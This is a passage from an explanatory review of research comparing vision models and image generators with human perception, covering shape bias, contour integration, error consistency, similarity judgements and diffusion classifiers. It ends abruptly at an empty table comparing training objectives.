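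Turning up the diagonal feature during generation did not produce diagonal pictures either. The feature responds to diagonal compositions, but there is no evidence that the generator uses it to create them, unlike the directions that Kwon and colleagues found. The study covers one layer of one fine-tuned model.

### Answers drawn as pictures

In April 2026, Gabeur and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an image generator's knowledge by having it draw the answers to vision tasks. They continued training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original data with a very small share of vision tasks mixed in, and called the result Vision Banana. They did this without adding parts to the network or using a special loss.

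For segmentation, the prompt assigns a colour to each category, such as red for the cat and yellow for the background. The model generates a new picture in those colours, and a program gives each pixel the category with the nearest colour. A pixel of (250, 20, 10) is close to pure red, (255, 0, 0), so the program labels it as cat.

Depth requires a colour for every distance. Gabeur and colleagues first convert a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

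f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

A distance of 1 metre gives 0.17, 10 metres gives 0.75 and 90 metres gives 0.99, so nearby objects get most of the range. Each number corresponds to a colour on a path from black to white along the edges of a cube whose axes are red, green and blue. To read the depth of a pixel, a program finds the point on the path closest to the pixel's colour and reverses the formula. In a phone photograph of a temple in Kyoto, one point decoded to 13.71 metres, and the distance on Google Maps was 12.87 metres.

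On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 categories, the image generator Vision Banana scored 69.9 and Meta's segmentation model SAM 3 scored 65.2. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the total area they cover together, averaged over the categories. Neither model had trained on Cityscapes. SegMan-L, a specialist trained on that dataset and its fixed list of categories, scored much higher, at 84.2.

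The depth score is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Vision Banana averaged 0.929 on four datasets, and the specialist Depth Anything 3 averaged 0.918.

| Dataset | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE-Indoor | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

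Vision Banana's lead over Depth Anything 3 comes from one dataset, DIODE-Indoor. Without it, Depth Anything 3 would be ahead by 0.944 to 0.933, though it uses information about the camera's lens that Vision Banana doesn't. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored 0.643, while another specialist, UniK3D, scored 0.840.

The tuning did not noticeably harm the model's ability to generate or edit pictures. People preferred the tuned model's new pictures to those of the original Nano Banana Pro in 53.5% of comparisons, and its edits of existing pictures in 47.8%.

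### Was the knowledge there before the tuning?

Gabeur and colleagues take these scores as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already represented depth and objects, and that the tuning only taught it an output format. Several of their observations fit this. Untuned generators can already draw pictures that look like depth maps, though not in colours that a program can convert to metres. The depth examples used for tuning all came from computer-rendered scenes, yet the model works on real photographs. It also followed descriptions such as "crescent-shaped croissants" when separating individual objects, although the tuning for that task had not included free-form descriptions.

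But a high score after tuning doesn't show how much of the ability the generator had before. A very small share of a very large training run can still be many examples. The outlines in the tuning data came from another of Google's models, so some of the segmentation skill may have come from that model. And a large network with different earlier training might have learned the same tasks from the same examples.

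Gabeur and colleagues do not report a control that puts other networks through the same tuning. These networks would have the same size and design as the generator and learn from the same pictures and captions, but with another objective, such as matching captions or predicting the features of hidden patches. One more network would start the tuning from random weights. If the generator clearly outperformed them all, learning to generate would have contributed something that the tuning did not. Repeating the comparison with less and less tuning data would make the test more informative, because a network that already represents depth should need few examples to express it in colours.

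### Video generators as vision learners

The closest thing to a control comes from video. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, built GenCeption from a video generator. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind argues video generators already contain the world models* identifies that generator as an open-source model from Alibaba. GenCeption receives the clean latent of a video and a prompt that names the task, and produces its output in a single pass instead of removing noise in many steps. The generator had learned to predict the velocity (noise minus clean latent), so Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of its output, which brings it closer to a clean latent that the decoder can turn into a picture. They then tune the model.

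They also tuned VideoMAE V2, which had been trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, and V-JEPA, which had been trained to predict features of the hidden parts. With the same tuning data and a comparable size, the generator estimated depth better than either. It matched leading specialist models with 7 to 500 times less training data, not counting the huge collection of videos it had learned from before tuning. A version tuned only on computer-generated videos of people also worked on real footage and on animals and robots.

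The starting network mattered, so the tuning data alone are unlikely to explain the results. But generation may not be the reason, because the three networks had also learned from different videos, and only the generator had learned from captions.

King and colleagues avoided the problem of tuning by leaving the generator's weights unchanged and training only small models, called probes, on its features. They used two kinds of probe to identify actions in Something-Something V2, a set of clips of people handling objects. A linear probe, which first averages over the whole video, worked best about 70% of the way through Veo 3's layers, at a noise level of 60%. A probe that uses attention instead of averaging worked best slightly deeper, at 30% noise. They attribute this to the features recording finer details at lower noise, scattered over the video, which averaging would lose. They also report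 competitive results on depth and camera position with unchanged generators. These results are more direct evidence of existing knowledge than any score after tuning.

Both probes became much less accurate in the last layers of Veo 3, apparently because those layers reconstruct the picture. GenCeption takes its answers from the last layer. If probe accuracy also drops in the last layers of Alibaba's model, the tuning must have changed what reaches the last layer, which is more than teaching the generator a format for answers it could already give.

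## Do vision models recognise objects by the same cues as people?

A probe can show that a network's features encode outlines or depth, but not which of these the network uses to choose a label. To find that out, experimenters alter one cue in a picture and compare how people's and networks' answers change. They have studied shape and texture most. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the outline and the fur are visible, so an observer can identify the cat from either one alone.

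### When shape and texture disagree

The cue-conflict test uses pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, counting only decisions for one of these two objects:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

If a classifier labels 100 such pictures and chooses the shape for 30, the texture for 50 and some other object for 20, its shape bias is 30/80 = 37.5%. People average about 96%.

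Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that convolutional networks labelled the test pictures mostly by texture. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouettes of objects with the surfaces of other objects. Shape had some influence on the networks' labels for man-made things, but little or none for animals. The networks could not classify glass figurines.

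Those networks are now old, and Muttenthaler and colleagues cite later work that reduced the reliance on texture by varying the training pictures, training on adversarially altered ones, or using more data. Some current systems can also recognise objects without any texture. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that AI tools recognised a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette.

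Even for older networks, a low shape bias may be poor evidence of how they recognise ordinary photographs, where the cues don't conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. It weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% when overall shape was. A finer 6 × 6 shuffle, which also breaks up local shapes, lowered accuracy the most for both ResNet-50 and people, though people still kept 76% of theirs.

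ResNet-50 therefore depends less on texture than its choices in the cue-conflict test suggest. But the 3 × 3 shuffle provides little evidence that the model recognises objects by their overall shape, since it lost only 17% of its performance when that shape was gone.

### Preferring shape and representing the whole

Shape bias measures a preference for shape over texture, so a network can have a high shape bias while recognising few objects. Suppose a classifier chooses the shape for 3 of 100 cue-conflict pictures, the texture for 1 and something else for 96. Its shape bias is 75%, because the measure counts only the 4 pictures for which it chose the shape or the texture. A network could also choose "cat" because of one pointed ear on the outline, without representing how the ears, back and tail fit together. To test whether a network represents this arrangement, experimenters rearrange an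 object's parts without changing the parts themselves.

In their 2018 paper, Baker and his co-authors disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers altered the contour only locally, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and Elder (2022) ran a similar test with animal silhouettes, again disrupting the overall arrangement while preserving local features.

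Newer networks do better on a stricter version of the test. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) built pairs of pictures that show two different objects but consist of exactly the same patches in different layouts. A network that ignores the layout will tend to give both pictures the same label, which can be right for only one of them. The score therefore counts only pairs in which the network labels both correctly.

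Across 86 networks, vision transformers trained on captions or on pictures alone scored well. Convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on category labels failed, even when they were as accurate on ordinary pictures. The training signal evidently matters more here than the use of attention, but the successful networks also rely on attention. Their tokens kept precise information about position into the deeper layers while taking in information from distant patches, and the score collapsed when Doshi and colleagues blocked that exchange in the middle layers.

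In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and colleagues tested the ability more broadly by comparing people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, some pictures were plain black silhouettes, and others showed a texture such as fur with no outline. In a third kind, many small copies of objects filled the frame, which preserved the objects' inner details but destroyed their usual outline.

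The networks did worse than people whenever only the overall shape could identify the object. Networks trained on pictures and text came closer to people overall, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) quotes Biyu He as saying that no model has fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition.

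In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still named the objects easily, while most networks answered "crossword", "chain mail" or "window grille". The black silhouettes are clearer evidence of an inability to recognise shapes, because they have no competing texture. A surface covered in crosses does look like a crossword, so the wrong answers here may partly reflect a preference for texture, as in the cue-conflict test.

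Shape also includes more than the outline. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made 120,000 pictures of objects with their textures replaced, seen from many angles. How much shading, shadows and lines inside the outline helped people depended on whether the object was shown from a typical angle. The researchers link this to a representation of the object's volume, which comparing flat pictures would not require.

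### Outlines in fragments

Objects in everyday scenes often hide parts of one another, but people readily join the visible pieces of an outline. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, measured this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They took 48 pictures of objects from 12 categories, extracted the outlines and broke them into fragments. Half the participants saw the fragments as short lines that followed the direction of the outline, and the other half saw them as spots with no direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of what would fit along the outline without overlap. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. Guessing among the 12 categories would be right 8.3% of the time.

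The researchers first used classifiers unchanged, converting their ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. They then gave each network a better chance by fitting a new linear classifier to its features, with 120 fragmented pictures for each condition. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of fragments. The fitted lines give these averages:

| Fragments shown | People | Networks, unchanged | Networks, with a fitted classifier |
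|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With very few fragments, the fitted networks did about as well as people, but adding fragments helped people far more. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe the networks as barely above chance at 35% even after fitting, which is harsher than their own line implies. Most networks were near perfect on the colour photographs, so their difficulty was with the fragments.

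GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was an exception, coming close to human accuracy without any fitting. It is unlikely to have learned the stimuli, because they were not public when the researchers submitted the paper. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a later summary from the same laboratory, claims that all networks fell far below people on fragmented pictures. That may be true of the 1,038 networks, but it leaves out GPT-4o's result.

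The size of the training set best predicted a network's accuracy (a correlation of 0.81, or about two thirds of the variation). Computation per picture correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.33), and the type of network mattered little. Only networks trained on about five billion pictures approached human accuracy. Most networks, like people, did better with directed lines than with spots, and this advantage grew with the size of the training set. Networks trained on fragmented outlines acquired a higher shape bias than networks trained specifically to use shape, so learning to join up an outline can also change how much a network relies on shape.

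### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Accuracy on altered pictures shows how often a network fails, and error consistency (κ) shows whether it fails where people do. The two observers need not be equally accurate. Suppose a person and a classifier label the same 100 distorted pictures:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 66 | 24 |
| Person wrong | 4 | 6 |

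The person is right on 90 pictures and the classifier on 70. They agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 66 + 6 = 72. With unrelated errors, they would agree on a share of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Error consistency is then

κ = (0.72 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.18

Even if the classifier had failed on all ten pictures the person got wrong, the two would have agreed on only 80 pictures, and κ would have been only 0.41. A gap in accuracy therefore limits how high κ can be, and comparisons at different levels of distortion may rank networks differently.

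Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, addressed this by ordering distortions according to how hard people find them. The usual settings are not comparable, because a blur of strength 5 has no natural equivalent in noise or contrast. The researchers used existing human data on 65 distortion conditions and gave each a score called Glass's Δ:

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, each converted to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and s_u is the standard deviation for the undistorted pictures. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the logits are about 2.94 and 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is −3.1.

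A statistical model sorted the pictures into four groups by their scores. People recognise pictures in the first group almost as well as undistorted ones. The next two groups, which Xu and colleagues call "near" and "far", show moderate and severe loss of accuracy. In the last group, people do no better than chance. The researchers excluded this group because shared failure there gives no information about strategy.

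They combined κ with a measure of how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong. They then divided the combined score between each network and people by the combined score between pairs of people. If these scores are 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.5.

For near distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted pictures. For far distortions, the transformers made the more human-like errors, and the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. Models trained on pictures and text, such as CLIP, ranked high for both kinds of distortion. None of the models agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

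One explanation the researchers offer is that mild distortion leaves both shape and texture partly intact. Because the two cues usually go together, a network that relies on texture can then fail on the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. Severe distortion removes fine texture, so the network and the person fail on different pictures.

The rankings warrant some caution because only four people saw each condition, and the paper lists EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a vision transformer. CLIP and the other models trained on text also learned from different pictures than the rest of the models did, so their advantage may not come from language.

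### What predicts agreement about similarity?

The odd-one-out test instead measures which properties make two objects alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues used photographs from a collection called THINGS, for which 5,301 people had made 1.46 million choices. To find the highest score any model could reach, the researchers who collected the choices asked for 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. If 15 of 25 people pick the candelabra from a knife, a table and a candelabra, a model that also picks the candelabra matches only 60% of the answers, and no other choice would match more. Averaging the best possible score over all the triplets gives the ceiling of about 67%.

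ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted how well networks agreed with people, so Muttenthaler and colleagues varied one thing at a time. Changing the training objective of a ResNet-50 substantially changed its agreement with people. Agreement stayed similar across designs trained with the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied a good deal. Making the networks larger did not consistently increase agreement.

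Models trained on pictures with text, or on labelled collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, agreed most with people. Among the models trained with text, though, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less. Among networks trained without labels, those trained to distinguish two views of one picture from views of other pictures agreed with people more than several trained only to make the two views match.

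Agreement also depended on what distinguished the odd one out. The networks' features captured food and animals well, but not sport or royalty, especially when the networks were trained only on ImageNet. A crown and a throne look little alike, and people connect them through what they know about kings and queens. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* reports a similar contrast from another study, in which people relied more on what objects mean and networks more on visual properties such as shape and colour.

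Some of this disagreement may therefore come from culture more than vision. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures by a rule and then had to apply the rule to new ones. They succeeded with many visual rules, such as animate against inanimate, but failed with culturally defined ones. They behaved more like networks trained only on pictures than like people.

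### Between a duck and a rabbit

Most of these tests assume that a picture has a correct answer. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used pictures that lie between two objects, inspired by the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. They mixed the CLIP text encodings of "a duck" and "a rabbit",

mixture = (1 − α) · duck + α · rabbit

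and gave the result to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in place of an ordinary prompt. Five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six strengths of guidance and ten noise samples produced 300 pictures.

People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture. For eight ImageNet classifiers, the researchers added up the probabilities of the duck categories and of the rabbit categories, and drew simulated choices from the two totals. They then fitted the same curve to people and classifiers:

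P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − m)))

The boundary m is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely, and β sets how sharply their probabilities change around it. With m = 0.4 and β = 10, the probability of answering "rabbit" for an even mixture (α = 0.5) is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

The classifiers switched to "rabbit" at lower values of α than people, who switched closer to 0.5. Most classifiers also changed their answers more sharply than people did. In a second series between an elephant and a rabbit, people again switched closer to the midpoint, but the gap was smaller. Vision transformers, convolutional networks and a network designed to imitate the visual system all switched at similar points.

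The evidence that people and classifiers differ is that they put the boundary in different places for the same pictures. People's boundary is near 0.5, but that does not make it correct, because an even mixture of two text encodings may not produce a picture that is half duck. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the classifiers' training or from some property of generated pictures that affects classifiers more than people.

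### Are more accurate models worse models of primate vision?

About a decade ago, neuroscientists found that networks trained to label photographs could predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. They fitted a weighted sum of a network's features to a neuron's responses to some pictures, then used it to predict the neuron's responses to others. At first, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made better predictions, which raised hopes that building more accurate networks would also produce good models of biological vision.

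Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, argue that this trend has reversed. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, predictions of neurons' responses improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and accounted for roughly half the variation in those responses, then worsened. The researchers found a reversal again when they tested hundreds of networks from a standard library. Of these, 111 labelled pictures as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

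Linsley and colleagues also tested whether people and networks rely on the same parts of a picture. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the regions that helped most in recognising an object. The researchers compared these with the regions where small changes to the pixels most affected a network's decision. A ResNet-50 trained on adversarially altered pictures matched people best, accounting for about half the variation in what they highlighted. The match fell steeply for more accurate networks, which the researchers attribute to the networks' use of features such as background texture.

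The reversal applies only to some kinds of similarity. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate networks have come to agree more with people's decisions in recognition experiments, including their errors. The contour study also found that networks trained on more data did better at a task that is easy for people. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier results in which networks trained on more data made more human-like errors without necessarily fitting brain data better. A network's answers can thus become more like people's while its features become less like those in the primate brain. The later title of Linsley and colleagues' paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), is easier to defend than a claim that similarity has declined in general.

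The cause is uncertain too. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, training data nor network type explained why some predicted the neurons better than others. The strongest support for the researchers' explanation is that networks predicted the neurons better when trained to rely on the same image regions as people.

A network could closely match activity in parts of the human visual cortex and still lack people's sensitivity to how an object's features are arranged. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared photographs of objects with artificial pictures that contained similar visual features in scrambled arrangements. People are very sensitive to such differences, but activity in the areas of their visual cortex that respond to particular categories did not distinguish the photographs from the scrambled versions, and neither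 did ImageNet-trained networks. The researchers conclude that these areas of the cortex encode objects much as they would textures.

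## Are image generators closer to human vision than classifiers are?

Most of the networks in the comparisons above learned to label pictures or to match them to captions. An image generator learns to produce pictures, and according to an old argument, this should bring it closer to human vision. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, trace the argument to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that the brain may have to infer what caused the signals from the senses. To do that, it needs an internal model of how objects give rise to pictures. Researchers call training generative if a network learns which pictures are probable, and discriminative if it learns only to tell categories apart.

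### How a diffusion model can classify

To compare a generator with people on recognition, researchers need to get labels from it. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, both from March 2023, show how to do this without further training. The method assumes that a denoiser predicts the noise in a cat photograph better when the prompt is "cat" than when it is "dog".

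The procedure adds random noise to the picture at a random level. It then runs the denoiser once for each candidate label, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat", and measures how far each prediction is from the noise it added. After many repetitions with new noise, it chooses the label with the lowest average error:

label = argmin_y average over t and ε of [ w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖² ]

Here y is the label in the prompt, and w_t is a weight for each noise level. For example, the denoiser might make these predictions for the two-number latent from earlier, (1, −0.5), in three draws with equal weights.

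| Noise added | Prediction with "cat" | Error | Prediction with "dog" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.05 | (0.1, −0.6) | 0.32 |
| (−1, 0.2) | (−0.6, 0.5) | 0.25 | (−0.9, 0.4) | 0.05 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.10 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.34 |

The average error is 0.13 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". The second draw alone would have given "dog", which is why the method needs many draws. Each draw uses the same noise for both labels, so neither label is tested on an easier sample.

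The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label for a picture is the one under which the picture is most probable, and a low denoising error indicates a high probability. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that the drawback is the amount of computation. With 1,000 categories and 50 draws for each, classifying one picture takes 50,000 runs of the denoiser, while an ordinary classifier needs only one run.

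### The case for generators

Jaini and colleagues applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to Imagen, a Google diffusion model that works directly on pixels. They also tested Parti, a Google generator that produces a picture one token at a time, so it can compute the picture's probability under each prompt in a single pass. The test pictures came from 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures, and photographs with blur, noise or rotation. Ninety people had sorted the same pictures into 16 categories in a laboratory.

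| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

All three generators had a shape bias of 92% to 99%, which is within the range of individual people. No earlier model had reached that range. Some of their lead over CLIP comes from the wording of prompts. CLIP's shape bias was 80% with the single prompt the generators used and 57% with its usual set of 80 prompts.

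The evidence on errors is weaker. On the cue-conflict pictures, the generators' errors were more like people's than the classifiers' errors were. Across all 17 sets, only Imagen was ahead of the classifiers. It beat the better version of CLIP by 0.03, which may be too small a difference to be reliable, given what Klein and colleagues found. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog when asked.

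Jaini and colleagues suspected that the shape bias came from the noise in diffusion training, which hides fine texture before it hides outlines. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test pictures were noisy too. But with noisy test pictures, its accuracy fell to 43% and its error consistency to 0.18, so the noise raised its shape bias without making its mistakes more like people's. Noise also can't be the whole explanation, because Parti's shape bias reached 92% without diffusion training.

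### The effect of shrinking the picture

Imagen normally generates a picture of 64 × 64 pixels and enlarges it with two further models. Jaini and colleagues used only the first model, so they had to shrink every test picture to 64 × 64, while CLIP received 224 × 224. Each pixel in the smaller version covers about 12 pixels of the larger one. Fine stripes in a cat's fur average out to a flat colour, but the outline of the cat survives. Shrinking a picture, like blurring it, is a form of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure.

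In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (February 2026), Wolff, Klein and colleagues asked whether this step could explain Imagen's scores. They used a large OpenCLIP model, ViT-H-14, without changing its weights. In one condition they shrank the test pictures to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur (standard deviation σ = 2.5 pixels), which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

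| | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures unchanged | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring brought OpenCLIP's shape bias and accuracy to the human average and made its errors more humanlike than Imagen's. Stronger blur kept raising the shape bias, but error consistency with humans peaked and then fell. Blurring had the same effect on almost all the other networks that Wolff and colleagues tried. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with a blur of σ = 3, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained on noise.

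Part of the gain probably comes from closing the accuracy gap, since a difference in accuracy limits κ. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because Imagen's overall accuracy was already close to people's, yet its κ was only 0.31.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the gain to the test conditions. Each picture spanned three degrees of the visual field and appeared for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it. People are poor at detecting fine detail in so short a glimpse. Human sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns, measured at 200 milliseconds, roughly matches the profile of a Gaussian blur with σ = 2.5 pixels, and filtering the pictures by that sensitivity curve gave a κ of 0.365. The networks had thus been using detail that the participants could hardly see. Nobody knows yet whether blurring would help as much when people can look for longer.

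The researchers also computed the filter that maximised error consistency, and it too kept mainly coarse structure. Its κ of 0.38 is probably optimistic because they scored the filter on the same pictures they had used to compute it.

Shrinking the picture can therefore explain most of Imagen's shape bias and all of its lead in error consistency. It does not explain the shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received pictures of 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels respectively. Only their shape bias needs explaining, since both scored below the unfiltered OpenCLIP in error consistency. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder may discard some of the texture, but Wolff and colleagues did not test this and ran no generator themselves.

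### Errors added up over the whole picture

A classifier that prefers shape to texture may still rely on other cues that mislead it. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2, used as a classifier, with OpenCLIP ViT-H-14. Both models use the same text encoder, so any difference between them can't come from how the prompts are encoded.

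Stable Diffusion was better than OpenCLIP at assigning a colour to the right object. Given a picture of, for example, a strawberry and a banana, the models had to choose the colour of the strawberry. OpenCLIP chose the correct colour in 11% of cases and the other fruit's colour in 87%. Stable Diffusion chose the correct colour in 21% and the other fruit's in 64%. Stable Diffusion was also right more often about shape, size and temperature, but less often about material (8%, against 26% for OpenCLIP).

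It lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the background changed. It was also more likely to miss a mistake in a caption if the mistake concerned one of the smaller objects. Both weaknesses fit the way the method adds up errors over the whole picture. Suppose a cat fills 10% of the frame, and the prompt "cat" gives an error 0.05 lower per cell there than the prompt "dog" does. If "dog" suits the background better and gives an error 0.01 lower per cell in the other 90%, the method chooses "dog", because its advantage averages 0.009 over the whole picture and that of "cat" averages only 0.005.

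### Illusions

Jaini and colleagues also used four pictures that people can see in two ways: the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a woman who can look young or old, a rock that resembles a face, and a portrait the painter Arcimboldo composed of vegetables. The generators Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse redrew each picture to fit a prompt such as "an image of a duck". The duck came out facing left and the rabbit facing right, as people see them.

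However, the prompt named the animal, so the test doesn't show that the generators would have recognized it without that help. Muse passed even though the labels the researchers extracted from it for ordinary pictures were no better than chance. The extraction method may be at fault for those poor labels. *Visual Anagrams* (2023) offers a different kind of evidence. It describes how to make diffusion models produce pictures that work as illusions for people, showing different things in different views.

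Colour illusions allow a stricter test, since two patches with identical colour values look different to people only because of their surroundings. *The Art of Deception* (2024) found that the intermediate steps of diffusion models show colour shifts like those people experience. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) tested the features of six denoisers on 35 colour illusions. In every denoiser, at least one layer's responses to the two identical patches differed by half a standard deviation or more. The effect was weaker in three discriminative models.

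In one denoiser, Ranka and Chopra switched off 140 channels that distinguished the patches. This reduced the difference between the patches at a nearby layer by 44%, while switching off 140 random channels reduced it by 5% on average. But when they copied the illusion-related activity into the processing of a picture without the illusion, the colours of the output did not measurably change. This makes sense because the network learns to restore true colours, and an illusion in the output would increase its loss.

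Ranka and Chopra also found that the denoiser's activity followed a standard model of human brightness perception for grey patterns (a correlation of up to 0.78), but not for the 35 colour illusions, where the correlation was about zero. They cite a 2019 study in which illusions biased two classifiers' decisions in the same direction as people's, so susceptibility to illusions is not unique to generators.

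### Which photographs a generator represents as alike

A generator could choose labels as people do and still represent photographs differently. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* checked for this with the odd-one-out test, which needs no labels. It compared photographs using the denoiser's features, recorded without a prompt and averaged over all positions.

At its best layer, Stable Diffusion 1.5 agreed with people on 45.3% of triplets, Stable Diffusion Turbo on 45.5% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 43.3%. Chance is 33.3% and the ceiling is about 67%. These scores were below the average of the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had tested, and close to those of networks trained without labels on ImageNet, although Stable Diffusion was trained on far more images. The best features came from the second half of the U-Net rather than its middle layer, where Kwon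 and colleagues had found directions for attributes such as smiling. A learned linear transformation raised agreement, as it does for classifiers, but Stable Diffusion still agreed with people less than models trained to match pictures with captions did.

Naming the object in the prompt kept agreement steady even at noise levels that hid most of the photograph. For Turbo and 2.1, the text encoder's features for the object names alone scored 48.5%, more than any layer of the denoiser scored from the photographs. By this measure, the text encoder in these two generators represents similarity more as people do than the denoiser does.

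### Changing only the training objective

Imagen and CLIP differ in size, training data, input and text encoder as well as in what they learned to do. In May 2026, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective alone. They used joint energy-based models, in which the scores of an ordinary classifier serve two purposes. If f(x)[y] is the score for category y on picture x, then

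p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σₖ exp(f(x)[k])

p(x) = Σₖ exp(f(x)[k]) / Z

The first formula gives the usual probability of a label. The second gives the probability of the picture itself, where the constant Z makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. Suppose the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 3 and 1 for one picture, and 1 and −1 for another. The probability of "cat" is 0.88 for both, because only the difference between the scores matters. But the sums of the exponentials of the scores are 22.8 and 3.1, so the model treats the first picture as about seven times as probable as the second.

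Training maximises

α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y | x)

Training is purely discriminative when α = 0 and purely generative when α = 1. The factor c keeps the two parts comparable in strength. Adding up Z over every possible picture is impossible, so training instead raises the sum for real pictures and lowers it for pictures that the network generates. The network generates each of these pictures in 20 small, noisy steps towards higher probability.

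Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 models, with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six tests.

| Test | α with the best match to people |
|---|---|
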